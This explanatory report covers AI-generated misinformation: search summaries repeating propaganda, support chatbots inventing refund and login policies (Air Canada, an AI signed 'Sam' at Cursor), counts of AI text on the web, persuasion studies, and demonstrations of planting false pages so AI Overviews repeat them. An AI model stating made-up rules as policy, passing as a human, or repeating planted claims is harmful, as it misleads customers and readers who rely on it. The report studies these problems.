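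NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* compares answers with links on the narrow subject of foreign propaganda. NPR, the American public radio network, worked with NewsGuard, a company that tracks false claims online. They chose 15 false stories that Russia, China, Iran or their allies had spread since December 2025 and wrote two questions about each, one neutral and one that assumed the story was true. For example, after Russia shelled a historic Ukrainian monastery, pro-Kremlin outlets blamed Ukraine, so one question was why Ukraine had bombed it.

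In July 2026 the researchers put the 30 questions to six chatbots and four search engines: Google, Microsoft's Bing, DuckDuckGo and Russia's Yandex. They also analyzed the AI summaries from every search engine except Yandex, which rarely produced one. Overall, the summaries debunked the false stories most of the time, but they left them unchallenged more often than ordinary search results did.

The companies' results differed widely, which the combined result doesn't show. Google's overviews debunked most of the stories and corrected the question about the monastery. Bing's summaries failed to debunk most of the stories they addressed, and DuckDuckGo's fell in between. Google produced an overview for 27 of the 30 questions, while Bing produced a summary for fewer than half. Because the test had so few answers and pooled the three products, it doesn't establish that Google's overviews did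 worse than Google's own links.

The scoring also favored ordinary results. NPR counted a page of links as a failure only if every relevant result repeated the false story, so one accurate article in eighth place was enough for the page to pass, even though many people would never have reached it. NPR judged each summary only on its own text. A fairer comparison would test what people believe after using each page.

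The chatbots, which people consult by choice, did better than both the summaries and the links. They could also search the web, so their results suggest that an AI can write from web pages without repeating propaganda. The search summaries may have come from smaller or faster models, or from software that did less to compare sources, but NPR's test can't show which.

Google disagreed with the method. It told NPR that such searches are rare and that many of the "failed" answers gave useful context and links. It also said it had already updated some responses. Microsoft's summaries no longer appear for the failed searches that NPR shared with the company.

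## What do customers come to believe from automated support replies?

Automated support replies have described refund rules and subscription limits that did not exist, and customers have believed them. Some spent money or cancelled accounts as a result. The documented cases don't show how often this happens, and nobody seems to have published an independent error rate for the support software that companies use.

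### Taking the company's word

Unlike a search summary, a support reply is hard to check elsewhere. No outside website is a better source on an airline's refund rule than the airline itself, and some answers depend on account records that only the company can see, so customers are usually sensible to believe the reply.

The company can also make a false reply true by honoring it. An airline whose chatbot wrongly promises a refund can pay it, but Google can't make a wrong dose safe after an AI overview has given it.

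Customers often have little choice about consulting the software. Malay Mail (2025) reported a warning from the Dutch data protection authority that "chatbots are becoming the main point of contact" while the option of reaching a human disappears. Customers whose problem isn't solved by one chatbot often end up with another. Many people avoid company chatbots when they can. The research company Gartner (2026) surveyed 3,566 customers and found them about three times as likely to use an outside AI tool for a service problem as the company's own chatbot. But people can report only the AI they recognize, so a survey like this would probably miss AI-written emails signed with a human name.

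### A refund rule Air Canada did not have

The best-documented case is *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a small-claims decision by British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal. Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in Ontario in November 2022, and Moffatt went to Air Canada's website the same day to book a flight from Vancouver. The airline offers reduced fares after a death in the immediate family. According to its chatbot, a customer who had already travelled could still get the reduced fare by submitting a form within 90 days of the ticket's issue. But the words "bereavement fares" in that reply linked to an Air Canada page that ruled out claims after travel.

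Moffatt bought two full-price tickets and applied for the refund within a week. Air Canada refused to pay it. A representative later admitted that the chatbot had used "misleading words", and the airline offered a $200 coupon, which Moffatt declined.

The tribunal treated the claim as one of negligent misrepresentation, which has five parts. It found all five:

- **Duty of care.** Air Canada owed Moffatt one because it was selling a service to a consumer.
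- **An untrue or misleading statement.** The chatbot's reply contradicted the airline's own page.
- **Negligence.** Air Canada had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate. It pointed out that the correct rule was elsewhere on the site, but did not explain why customers should trust that page more or check one part of the site against another.
- **Reasonable reliance.** Moffatt had no reason to know that one part of the site was accurate and another was not.
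- **Loss.** Moffatt would not have flown at the last minute at full price.

Air Canada also argued that it was not liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. Christopher Rivers, who decided the case, took this as a claim that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and called the argument "a remarkable submission". Rivers reasoned that the chatbot was part of the airline's website, so the airline was as responsible for its replies as for any ordinary page.

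The tribunal ordered Air Canada to pay C$812.02, of which $650.88 was damages. (Humans make mistakes too: the decision contains two addition errors of $10 each, which left the damages $20 too low.)

Air Canada lost partly because it presented so little evidence. It relied on its contract terms without supplying a copy, so a better-prepared company might do better. It also told the tribunal nothing about how the chatbot worked. The conversation took place almost three weeks before OpenAI released ChatGPT, and the false rule may well have come from a script that an employee wrote. The case is therefore better evidence of how a customer treats an automated reply than of AI making things up, although it is often told as a story about the latter.

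Moffatt also phoned the airline that day and asked an employee how large the discount would be. There is no evidence that the employee mentioned the rule about applying after travel. A customer who thinks they already know the deadline has little reason to ask about it.

### An email signed "Sam"

In April 2025 some users of Cursor, an AI programming tool, found that logging in on one computer logged them out on another. One of them wrote to customer support and received an email from "Sam", which was an AI. According to Fortune, the email described the logouts as "expected behavior" under a new login policy, but Cursor had no such policy.

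The user did not suspect this and posted about the reply on Reddit, where others took the post as official confirmation, according to *Company apologizes after AI support agent invents policy that causes user uproar* (2025). Those readers, who had never contacted support, learned a false rule from someone who believed it, and some said they were cancelling their subscriptions. eWeek reports that Cursor's co-founder Michael Truell eventually replied on Reddit, "We have no such policy".

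The two cases differ in what the customer knew about the sender. Both sides in Moffatt's case accepted that the replies had not come from an employee, while "Sam" looked like a person who could have asked a colleague or looked up the rule. A human name gives customers another reason to believe a reply, but Moffatt believed the chatbot without one.

The cases also differ in that Moffatt believed he had a right that did not exist, while Cursor's users believed they were subject to a made-up restriction. Customers usually discover that a right is false when they try to use it, but they may never discover a false restriction, because someone told that no refund is due has no reason to apply for one. Cursor's error surfaced because its users discussed it publicly and a founder replied. A customer wrongly refused a refund in a private chat may never find out, so published cases probably understate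 how often customers give up things they are owed because of automated replies.

### How often are the replies wrong?

Regulators have received complaints about chatbots but don't have an error rate. The Dutch data protection and consumer authorities described a rapid rise in reports of chatbots that gave incorrect answers or put people off without solving their problems (Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, *AP and ACM*, 2025). Complaints leave out satisfied customers, who would lower the apparent error rate, and customers who never realized they had been misled, who would raise it. In its *Call for Input*, the DRCF, a group of British regulators, still asks how to measure the quality of an AI service, including its accuracy.

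Asking customers whether an AI support bot has ever given them incorrect information wouldn't show how often its replies are wrong. It would show the share of customers who had ever noticed an error, which also depends on how many replies they had received. If 5% of replies were wrong and customers noticed every error, about 54% of them would have noticed at least one after 15 replies (1 − 0.95<sup>15</sup>). If only 1% were wrong, it would take 75 replies to reach about the same figure. A survey in which just over half of customers reported an error would therefore be consistent with either rate.

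Some polls measure reported success instead. In a YouGov poll of more than 2,200 people in Britain, reported by Compare the Cloud, half said they rarely or never get a successful outcome from AI-only customer service. Customers may well count it as a failure when a bot correctly refuses them a refund.

Even someone reading the transcripts could miss some errors. *CARE* (2026), a paper about customer-service AI, examines a refund chat from Saudi Arabia in August 2026. The customer had paid for an order that was never confirmed, and gave the merchant's name. The AI looked up an order from a different merchant, delivered three days earlier, and reported that there was no refund record. It never checked the right order, and the chat ended with a transfer to a human. The reply may have been true of the order the AI found, and a grader who compared it with the retrieved record would have found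 it well supported.

### Are human agents more accurate?

No published study seems to have checked automated and human replies to the same questions against a company's rules. *Agentic AI and Human-in-the-Loop Interventions* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) comes closest. In August 2024, Alibaba randomly divided 647 customer service workers on its shopping site Taobao into two groups. One group answered every chat themselves. In the other, an AI handled chats about standard problems, about 6% of the total, while the workers supervised and could take over.

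On those standard problems, chats in the AI group were 16.8% shorter. Customers were about as likely to contact Taobao again about the same issue within a week, but they rated the service 0.41 points lower on a five-point scale. The AI finished 35% of its chats without human help. The researchers matched these with similar human-handled chats and again found no clear difference in repeat contacts, but ratings were 0.86 points lower. Wang and colleagues think customers disliked the AI's style rather than its solutions.

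They may be right. The equal rates of repeat contact are mildly encouraging about accuracy, because wrong answers should bring some customers back. But these rates don't show that the answers were equally true, because a customer who is wrongly refused and believes the refusal has no reason to write again. Neither the monitoring software nor the supervisor had intervened in the chats that the AI finished alone, so those chats were probably also easier in ways the matching could not capture. The AI is more than two years old, and a current one would probably do better.

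In another experiment, 138 human agents received AI-written suggestions across more than 250,000 conversations. *The Fast-Talking AI Chat Agent*, from the Harvard Business School AI Institute, reports that the agents' messages then scored higher for information, solutions and empathy. This is a reason to expect more helpful replies, but a detailed message can still state the wrong deadline. A mystery-shopper test would check accuracy more directly by putting the same hundred questions to a company's chatbot and its phone line and comparing the answers with its written policy.

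### Do customers know that an AI wrote the reply?

Most people can probably tell when they are chatting live with an AI. *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026) describes an experiment in which people discussed policy issues with an AI. The experiment was about persuasion, not customer support, so it is relevant here only as a test of recognition. Among participants who saw no AI label, 98% said they had talked to a chatbot. Almost 30% of that group also remembered seeing a label, so asking customers is a poor way to find out whether a company disclosed its AI.

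A single written message gives fewer clues than a live chat. Walton College's *Should Businesses Use AI to Respond to Online Reviews?* describes research in which consumers generally could not distinguish businesses' replies written by ChatGPT-3.5 from those written by employees. Sam's email was closer to these replies than to a live chat. In a survey reported in *B2C Buyer Experience* (2026) by Invoca, a company that sells AI tools, 37% of American consumers said they had realized only afterward that a supposed human was an AI. The other 63% include people whom no AI had ever fooled and people who were fooled but never found out.

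Some replies don't fit either category. In *Generative AI in Action* (2026), another study at Alibaba, human agents had an assistant whose AI-written messages they could send as their own. Their customers were dealing with a person but may have been reading AI-written text. In the experiment with 138 agents, customers just transferred from a bot to a human sometimes suspected that the human was another bot because the replies came so fast. Slower replies improved customers' mood.

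### Does disclosure change what customers believe?

Telling customers that an AI wrote a reply often makes them like it less. Hao, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *When customers know it's AI*, had participants judge replies to complaints about food deliveries, then judge the same replies again after learning whether a person or an AI had written them. Participants thought the AI was competent at routine problems. When the complaint was emotional, they reacted badly to the AI's sympathetic language, especially once they knew an AI had written it. Participants more familiar with generative AI were more critical.

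Evidence from outside customer support is mixed on whether disclosing AI use lowers trust. Eller College of Management's *Eller Research Shows Disclosing AI Use Can Backfire* reports that disclosure lowered trust in all 13 of the college's experiments. *Writing with AI boosts trust-building efficiency* found no difference in trust between messages disclosed as AI-assisted and those disclosed as written alone. Li and Aral's test of search answers also found that an AI label had almost no effect. Perhaps people mind AI more in an apology, where sincerity matters, than in a plain statement of fact.

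None of these studies settles whether an AI label makes customers doubt a false rule. A customer can find an AI's apology hollow and still believe the refund deadline it gives. To test this, researchers could show people the same wrong deadline from a labelled chatbot and from "Sam", with no AI label, then ask when they must apply. *Justification for AI Use* (Grabe and Lübke, 2025) registers a field experiment that will test the effect of adding an explanation of why a company uses AI in its service calls. The experiment is planned to measure how often callers hang up or are transferred to human agents, but not what they believe.

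Companies have a commercial reason not to tell customers that they are dealing with an AI. In a sales experiment by Luo and colleagues, cited in *Criterion Validity of LLM-as-Judge for Business Outcomes in Conversational Commerce* (2026), disclosing that the seller was an AI cut purchase rates by more than 79%. That result is also an argument for requiring disclosure, because it shows that knowing about the AI changed customers' decisions. Britain's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) advises businesses to tell customers about an AI if knowing might affect their decisions. Under the CMA's *Complying with consumer law when using AI agents* (2026), a business is as responsible for its AI agent as for an employee, even if another company built the software. It must answer accurately about prices, products and rights, even when it has disclosed the AI.

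## How much of the web is written by machines, and does it persuade?

An AI model wrote or edited text on about a quarter of web pages, according to the most careful count so far. The share is higher among new pages and lower on the most prominent sites. Experiments show that AI-written arguments can change readers' opinions, at least for a few minutes, but participants read the text because a researcher gave it to them.

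### Old pages, new pages and new articles

In *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content*, Visokay, Pan and colleagues (2026) ran AI detectors, which estimate whether a machine wrote a text, on 5.1 million pages from Common Crawl, a public archive of regular web snapshots. In the August 2026 snapshot, 23.6% of pages contained AI-generated or AI-edited text, up from almost none before 2022. The count excludes pages with fewer than 500 characters of text and anything behind a login, so it misses much of social media.

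Pew Research Center's *How Much of the Internet Is Written With AI?* gives a much lower figure, finding signs of AI authorship on 10% of 10,000 English-language pages from July 2026. Visokay and colleagues used the same detector, Open Pangram, and put the share for English pages alone at 32.8%, so the gap is wider than it looks.

Part of the gap comes from the choice of pages. Visokay and colleagues calculate that their detector would flag only 13% to 19% of English pages if pages with little text were included. Pew also seems to have used a stricter setting, since it flagged about 1% of .com pages from before ChatGPT, while Visokay and colleagues flagged 5.2%. A stricter setting mislabels less human writing as AI but misses more AI text, and Pew did not adjust for what it missed.

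Both figures include pages that people wrote long before ChatGPT existed. Counts of newer text are higher. *The Impact of AI-Generated Text on the Internet* (Dolezal, Alam and colleagues, 2026) sampled pages when they first entered the Internet Archive. *AI Now Writes as Many Online Articles as Humans*, by the marketing agency Graphite, counted only articles and lists with a publication date.

| Source | Pages counted | Detector | AI share |
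|---|---|---|---|
| Visokay and colleagues | Pages of any age and language, August 2026 | Open Pangram and Binoculars, corrected for errors | 23.6% |
| Pew Research Center | English pages of any age, July 2026 | Open Pangram | 10% |
| Pew Research Center | English pages published since ChatGPT's release, July 2026 | Open Pangram | More than a third |
| Dolezal and colleagues | New English pages, first half of 2025 | Pangram v3 | About 35% |
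| Graphite | New English articles, first quarter of 2026 | Average of Pangram, GPTZero and Copyleaks | 49.9% |

Visokay and colleagues found that the AI share of the whole web grew by 4.6 percentage points a year from early 2023 to January 2025, and by 8.1 points a year since then. Graphite, however, found that the AI share of new articles has stayed near half since early 2025. If that were true of all new pages, the share across the whole web should rise more slowly as it approaches half. Perhaps the growth has moved to pages that are not articles, or website owners are rewriting old pages with AI. About four-fifths of the increase came from sites that few others link to, such as those of small businesses and local organizations, which fits either explanation.

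Even the highest of these figures is far below an earlier forecast. Axios' *AI writing hasn't overwhelmed the web yet* (2025) cites a 2022 report in which Europol, the European Union's police agency, estimated that AI would generate 90% of online content by 2026.

### How detector mistakes distort a count

A detector makes two kinds of mistake. It flags some human writing, and it misses some AI writing. If researchers know how often each happens, they can correct the total:

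true share = (share flagged − false-positive rate) ÷ (detection rate − false-positive rate)

A detector's false-positive rate is the share of human text it wrongly flags, and its detection rate is the share of AI text it catches. Suppose a detector with a 5% false-positive rate and a 90% detection rate flags 100 of 1,000 pages. The true share of AI-written pages is (0.10 − 0.05) ÷ (0.90 − 0.05), or about 5.9%, which is about 59 pages. The detector catches 53 of them and wrongly flags 47 of the other 941, so people wrote almost half the pages it flagged.

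The correction can also raise the estimated share of AI text. Open Pangram caught 72% of the AI text in one benchmark and wrongly flagged 4.5% of older English pages. If it flagged 20% of a set of pages, the corrected share would be about 23%.

To measure false positives, Visokay and colleagues used pages from 2019 to 2021, before ChatGPT existed, when hardly anyone was publishing AI text. Open Pangram flagged 28.5% of the older pages that combined English with another language, so its results for such pages need a correction. As a check, the team ran a newer commercial detector, Pangram 4, on 20,100 of the older pages, and it flagged two.

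In other languages, the main problem is that Open Pangram misses AI text. It caught only 36% in a test covering eight languages other than English. The team's estimate for pages with no English, 17.0%, is therefore much less certain than its English figure. The estimate ranged from 13.3% to 18.4% under different reasonable assumptions.

The hardest error to rule out is a change in the detectors' accuracy over time. Nobody can measure false positives on today's web in the same way, because nobody knows which of today's pages people wrote. Visokay and colleagues assumed that the detectors' error rates changed once, after 2021, and then stayed constant. That assumption gives estimates between 22.3% and 24.2%, depending on the model's other details. In a small pilot, they let the false-positive rate keep changing, and the estimate fell to between 9% and 22%. Both versions fitted the pilot data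 about equally well.

The lower figures would make sense if people had begun to write more like AI, because their own work would then look machine-written. Imitation could explain some of the rise in flagged pages, but probably not most of it, because AI writing tools are so cheap and popular. Still, the estimate of "about a quarter" is less certain than the team's published margin of error, 22.9% to 24.4%, implies.

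### Text that people and machines write together

No correction can settle how to count text that a person and a model wrote together. Visokay and colleagues tested their detectors on 258 essays and scientific texts that people had written with AI. According to the researchers who collected the texts, the model's contribution was typically about 77%. Open Pangram flagged 94% of the texts and Binoculars flagged 34%.

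The detectors give different results partly because they measure different things. Open Pangram was trained on examples of human, AI-edited and AI-generated text, while Binoculars measures how predictable the wording is to a language model. The counting rules also differ. Visokay and colleagues count pages that AI only edited, whereas Graphite generally counts an article only if AI wrote more of it than a person did.

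These detectors examine only wording, but for a study of beliefs, the source of the claims matters more. Suppose a reporter writes an article about a new tax and asks a model to rephrase every sentence, leaving her facts and argument unchanged. Another reporter asks a model to explain the tax and then rewrites the answer in his own style. A detector would probably flag the first article and pass the second, although the model had more influence on the second one's claims.

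### Newspapers and Wikipedia

In 2025, machine-written text was less common in newspapers than on the web as a whole. For *AI use in American newspapers is widespread, uneven, and rarely disclosed*, Russell, Karpinska and colleagues (2025) ran the AI detector Pangram on 186,507 articles that 1,528 newspapers published online that summer. It labeled 5.2% as AI-generated and another 3.9% as a mixture of human and AI writing.

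False positives barely affect this count. Pangram flagged only 5 of 5,029 opinion pieces (0.1%) from before December 2022. Missed AI text could make the true share somewhat higher. Some of the researchers work for Pangram Labs, which makes the detector, but a rival product, GPTZero, agreed with Pangram on 88% of a test set of 1,000 articles.

Russell and colleagues examined 200 flagged articles, each from a different newspaper, and found that only seven disclosed the use of AI, so readers had little chance of knowing about it. They also fact-checked 100 articles labeled AI-generated and 100 labeled human-written. They found at least one made-up or incorrect claim, such as a fabricated quotation or a wrong statistic, in 41% of the AI group and 5% of the human group.

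Dolezal and colleagues, by contrast, found no significant link between the amount of AI text on the web and the rate of false statements. They compared monthly samples from August 2022 to May 2025, which gave them only a few dozen data points. Other changes in the web could also have hidden an effect. Russell and colleagues tested this more directly by comparing the articles themselves, though their results may not apply outside newspapers.

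The evidence for reference pages is older. *Can we cite Wikipedia?* (2025) cites a 2024 study in which more than 5% of newly created Wikipedia articles contained passages that AI had probably written. The study's detectors were set to flag about 1% of older articles by mistake, so false positives could account for about a fifth of that 5%. Any AI-written text the detectors missed would make the true figure higher.

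Wikipedia had automated articles long before language models existed. According to *Machines in the Margins* (2025), the site's first bot created articles from US census results, and software generated more than half the articles in the Vietnamese and Serbo-Croatian editions. Unlike a language model, which can make up a number, a bot that copies a town's population into a fixed sentence can be wrong only if its data are wrong.

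### Pages published and pages read

AI text is most common on sites that probably have the fewest readers. Visokay and colleagues sorted websites by PageRank, a score based on how many other sites link to a site and how important those sites are. AI text appeared on 11.6% of pages on the highest-scoring sites, such as Yahoo and the *Financial Times*, and on 27.5% of pages on the lowest-scoring sites, which include those of a Swedish rabbit breeder and a dog-walking service in Louisville.

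PageRank also estimates how often someone who followed links at random would land on each site. Weighting the study's groups of sites by PageRank suggests that roughly 16% to 21% of the pages such a person reached would contain AI text, compared with 23.6% of all pages. But real people use search engines and apps and return to sites they know, so their exposure could be quite different.

The difference is larger among newspapers. Russell and colleagues found AI use in 1.7% of articles at newspapers with a print circulation above 100,000 and in 9.3% at smaller ones.

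Search engines may filter out many AI-written articles. Graphite reports that mainly AI-written articles "largely do not appear in Google". According to Particle.news' *Study Finds AI-Written Articles Now Roughly Equal Human Output Online*, Graphite found that people wrote 86% of the articles in top Google results. That leaves 14% for AI, although it wrote about half of new articles. The comparison exaggerates the filtering if the top results include many articles from before ChatGPT. Graphite suspects that AI articles also get fewer visits, but did not measure this.

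Even a count of visits would miss people who learn what a page says from an AI Overview.

### Does AI-written text change opinions?

In July 2024, 1,601 Americans read a short argument by OpenAI's GPT-4o for a policy, such as allowing colleges to pay student athletes. They rated their support for the policy from 0 to 100 before and after reading the argument, and support rose by an average of 9.74 points (Gallegos, Shani and colleagues, 2025, *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects*).

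The 9.74-point shift is probably close to the most a short message can produce, because the researchers deliberately chose four little-discussed policies on which few people had firm opinions and told GPT-4o to be persuasive. The study also had no control group that read nothing. People who answer the same question before and after reading an argument for one side may guess what the researchers hope to see, so part of the shift may not reflect a real change of mind.

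The experiment had no human-written message either, so it can't show whether AI persuades better than people do. Gallegos and colleagues took their method from Bai and colleagues, who found that AI-written policy messages shifted opinions more than a neutral text did, and about as much as messages by ordinary people. Readers described the AI's messages as logical and based on evidence, and the human ones as having more vivid imagery and personal stories. Professional writers might have done better than ordinary people, and current models might do better than the ones tested.

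If AI text is about as persuasive as human text, replacing one with the other won't necessarily change how much readers are influenced. It could still push them in a different direction if models favor particular positions. People could also see more one-sided text if AI makes it cheaper to produce. Neither experiment tested these possibilities. Experiments in which people talk with a chatbot study a different situation, because a chatbot, unlike an article, can respond to each person's objections.

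### Do labels reduce persuasion, or only trust?

Labeling a message as AI-written seems to reduce trust slightly and persuasion hardly at all. Gallegos and colleagues told some participants that an expert AI model had written the message, told others that a human policy expert had, and told the rest nothing about the author. Of those told nothing, 39% thought a person had written it, 31% thought an AI had, and the others were unsure.

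The AI label made no significant difference to persuasion. Compared with no label, it changed the shift in support by 0.11 points, with a margin of error from −1.73 to +1.96. Even at −1.73, the label would have removed less than a fifth of the message's 9.74-point effect. The label also did not significantly change how accurate people thought the message was. Older participants responded about 3 points less to a message labeled as AI than to one labeled as human, but the team found no clear difference for the other four personal characteristics it examined.

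Wang, Sturgis and de Kadt (2025), in *AI labeling reduces the perceived accuracy of online content*, did find that an AI label lowered trust. They showed 3,861 British adults an article about universal basic income, a regular payment to everyone, on a page that looked like BBC News. For about half of them, the article ended with a note that ChatGPT had generated it. Those readers rated it 0.16 points less accurate on a five-point scale than the others did and were less interested in learning more about the policy, but their support for the policy was not significantly different.

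One possible reason is that people can doubt the details of an argument and still accept its conclusion. Another is that the loss of trust was too small to have much effect on support. If a quarter of the drop in perceived accuracy had carried over, support would have fallen by only 0.04 points, which even a study this large could easily miss. The note also came after people had read the whole article, and a label above the headline might do more.

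The loss of trust may also depend on what people expect. Readers of a BBC page probably assume that a journalist wrote it, so the note could come as an unpleasant surprise. Participants marked the labeled article down less if they had first read that news organizations increasingly use AI. Li and Aral, who labeled a Google answer, found almost no effect on trust.

Wang, Sturgis and de Kadt also suggest that labels could make unlabeled text seem more reliable than it is, because readers may assume a person wrote it. Only seven of 200 flagged newspaper articles disclosed AI use, so that assumption would often be wrong.

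### Supply without readers, readers without a choice

Multiplying the amount of AI text on the web by the effects measured in experiments would not show how much that text influences people. Much of it describes roofing services or hair salons and doesn't argue for a position, while the experiments used one-sided arguments about public policy. Participants were also paid to read and read the whole message, whereas someone browsing can leave after a sentence.

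Some AI writing appears in newspaper opinion pieces, which are meant to persuade and have large audiences. Russell and colleagues found AI use in 4.5% of the opinion pieces that the *New York Times*, *Washington Post* and *Wall Street Journal* published in the summer of 2025, against 0.7% of the same papers' news articles. But most of the flagged pieces mixed human and AI writing, and many were by prominent guest authors who may have used a model only to polish arguments they already held.

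To connect the counts of AI-written pages with the experiments on persuasion, a study would have to record which pages people open in ordinary browsing, run the text through an AI detector, and ask about their beliefs before and after. Researchers could also hide AI-written pages from the search results of randomly chosen participants, much as Agarwal and Sen hid overviews. None of the counts or experiments described here used either method.

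## How do errors spread from AI text to people who never saw it?

An error in an AI summary can reach people who never saw the summary, because websites copy the error and readers repeat it. False claims published on a web page have appeared in AI Overviews within a day. Nobody seems to have measured how far such claims then spread by word of mouth.

The full loop has six steps, though the copying sometimes comes after the summary:

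1. Someone publishes a false claim, which an AI may have made up.
2. Other websites copy it.
3. A search engine's software retrieves one of these pages to answer a question.
4. A model restates the claim in a summary.
5. Someone reads the summary and repeats the claim.
6. Another person or an automated website publishes it again, and the new page looks like an independent source.

### A Google update that never happened

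In early 2026 Jon Goodey, a search marketer, noticed that the AI he was using to prepare a newsletter had invented a "core update", a broad change to how Google ranks pages. He published the false story on LinkedIn to see whether anyone would challenge it. Search Engine Journal's *SEO Test Shows It’s Trivial To Rank Misinformation On Google* reports that his article reached the first page of results for "Google March update 2026" and that an AI Overview presented the update as fact.

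Other websites then published detailed articles. One described a "Gemini 4.0 Semantic Filter" that did not exist, and another offered 2,000 words of advice on recovering from the update, according to the software company SEOPress (2026). A few readers disputed the story, but it was still in the news when Goodey published a disclaimer on March 17. Ten days later Google released a real core update, which probably made the invented one harder to spot.

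The other sites could have taken the story from the AI Overview, from LinkedIn or from one another, and neither account establishes which. The demonstration was also by someone in the search trade, on a subject the trade follows closely. News of an update attracts visitors and possible clients, so websites have a reason to publish it quickly. Fewer sites would probably copy a false claim about pruning roses.

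### Why thinly covered subjects are the most exposed

In *The AI Slop Loop*, the search consultant Lily Ray describes a similar demonstration from January 2026. She published an AI-written article about another invented update, with the detail that Google had approved it "between slices of leftover pizza". Within 24 hours, AI Overviews were repeating the story, including the pizza detail. One also connected it to Google's real trouble with pizza questions in 2024. Ray says her site was the only source for the claim.

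Thomas Germain, a BBC reporter, tried the same thing on a personal website that few people visited. His article named him the best technology journalist at eating hot dogs, and by the next day AI Overviews repeated the claim. Google told the BBC that "data voids" can lead to poorer results and that it was working to stop overviews from appearing in these cases.

A data void is a question that few or no reliable pages answer. When someone asks about ibuprofen and blood pressure, Google's software can draw on many pages from hospitals, pharmacies and health services that contradict a false one. A false page about an event that never took place may go uncontradicted, because people rarely publish pages saying that something didn't happen. Search Engine Journal and its competitors sensibly ignored Goodey's story, but this left Google's software with fewer denials to find.

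People search for many obscure things, even though, as Google correctly pointed out, very few would ever search for hot-dog-eating journalists. Someone who looks up an unfamiliar person or a small company is often about to trust them with money.

Even an official denial may not stop a false claim from spreading. *I Ran an AI Misinformation Experiment. Every Marketer Should See the Results* (Makosiewicz, 2025) describes a test conducted for Ahrefs, a company that sells search-marketing tools. Makosiewicz invented a maker of luxury paperweights and asked eight AI products 56 questions about it. Makosiewicz then posted a page of official answers on the company's website and, elsewhere, three false accounts that contradicted both that page and one another.

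Before the false accounts appeared, Google's Gemini chatbot and AI Mode often declined to treat the company as real. Afterward, both repeated an invented founder and location. Gemini and Perplexity, an AI search tool, repeated planted claims in 37% to 39% of their answers, while two ChatGPT models did so in less than 7%. People choose to consult these tools, and the test did not include AI Overviews, so its only use here is to show how differently AI products handle conflicting pages.

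Makosiewicz concludes that AI is more likely to repeat specific fiction than vague truth. That may be so, but the software had hardly any true details to choose from, because the official page withheld figures such as sales and the company had no real customers, employees or press coverage. An established business would be harder to misdescribe.

### Why several copies look like confirmation

Ray also found an error that nobody seems to have planted as a test. When she asked Perplexity for industry news in 2025, it described a "Perspective" update that Google had supposedly released that September. Perplexity cited blogs from two marketing agencies, and she judged both blogs to be AI-written. Months later, AI Overviews and AI Mode were still describing the update. Ray theorizes that automated websites copy one another until a claim appears on enough pages for search software to present it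 as fact.

Agreement between sources is usually good evidence, but only if each source did its own checking. Suppose three websites each publish a false report one time in ten. If they work independently, all three will be wrong about one time in 1,000 (0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1). If two of them copy the first, all three will be wrong one time in ten, though a reader sees three links in either case.

Ray's January test counts against part of her theory, because a single page was enough. Copies may matter more when accurate pages also exist, but none of these demonstrations varied only the number of copies.

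The simulation in *When Generated Information Returns* (Liu, 2026) comes closer to a controlled test. Four AI models wrote short articles over five rounds from a mix of accurate and false reports. In one version, the last three rounds reused the models' earlier articles as source material. The other version used copies of the original reports instead. By the final round, the complete false claim appeared in 92 of 96 articles with recycling and 85 of 96 without it.

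However, fewer articles endorsed the claim with recycling (14) than without it (22). The models had begun to attribute it to other people instead. In one article about a NASA briefing in Washington, the model wrote that most community posts placed it in Houston. This wording is more cautious than a flat assertion, but it still exposes the next writer to the wrong city.

One model, Kimi, accounted for six of the seven additional articles, and the other models barely changed. False reports outnumbered accurate ones by three to one in the material that Liu supplied, which helps explain why the error was so common even without recycling. No people took part, so the simulation can't show whether readers would have believed the cautious versions.

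The caution might not last anyway. *Lost Before Translation* (2026) found that when AI models retell a text to one another many times, the text gradually loses both facts and expressions of uncertainty.

### How often do summaries cite machine-written pages?

Roughly one in ten of the pages that AI Overviews cite on health, finance, law and politics may be AI-written. Lambert reports this result in *10.4% of AI Overview Citations are AI-Generated* for Originality.ai, which sells an AI detector. The company ran 29,000 searches and could not classify 15.2% of the cited pages, mostly because they had too little text or the links were broken. Leaving those pages out raises the share to 12.3%.

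More than half of the citations came from outside the first 100 ordinary search results. The detector flagged 12.8% of these as machine-written, compared with 7.7% of citations from within the first 100. Machine-written sources are therefore more common among pages that searchers would hardly ever have found on their own.

Kakimov, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing Citation Behavior in AI-Generated Search Summaries*, found that overviews cite AI-written pages more often than human-written ones, even at the same search rank. They took their searches from the same collection of Bing queries, so this is not clearly an independent check. The finding also doesn't show that Google's software favors machine-written prose, because AI-written pages may be more likely to answer a common question directly.

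AI search tools that people choose to use have the same problem. Allaham and Diakopoulos (2026), in *Synthetic Sources?*, put 712 questions to ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity. Of the cited pages they could read, they classified about 16% as AI-written, ranging from 7.3% for ChatGPT to 27.8% for Copilot. The true figures could be higher, because their detector had missed about 31% of the articles in a test set from sites that journalists had identified as AI-written. When a chatbot relies on Factually, a frequently cited site that describes itself as an "AI-powered research tool", it is summarizing what another AI wrote.

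Visokay and colleagues found AI text on roughly a quarter of all web pages, and most of these shares are well below that. The studies used different detectors and settings, but the gap suggests that search engines filter out some AI text. AI-written pages can be accurate, and none of these audits checked whether the cited ones were, so the audits can't show how many errors reach readers this way.

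### A suspicious person who checks

In August 2026 American prosecutors charged two men with wire fraud and conspiracy. One of them, Daejon Love, allegedly told women he met through dating apps that he played football for the San Francisco 49ers, then persuaded them to put money into investments that did not exist. *Man Posing As San Francisco 49er Charged* (U.S. Attorney's Office, District of Oregon, 2026) reports takings of about $1.3 million and 26 identified victims. *Daejon Love, man accused of posing as 49ers player, indicted* (CBS News) reports a later indictment for conspiracy. The charges are unproven, and both men are presumed innocent.

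Some of the women became suspicious and looked Love up online. According to a court document quoted in *Man Used Poisoned Google AI Overviews to Trick Women* (Dupré, 2026), search engines and AI "occasionally stated that Love was a bonafide 49ers player". The document attributes this to his false posts on social media. Ray and Germain exploited the same kind of gap, because a team's roster lists its players but not the people who falsely claim to be on it.

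Love also reportedly shared screenshots of an AI Overview that called him a wide receiver for the team. If so, people who had never searched for him saw a summary that was based on his posts and seemed to confirm them.

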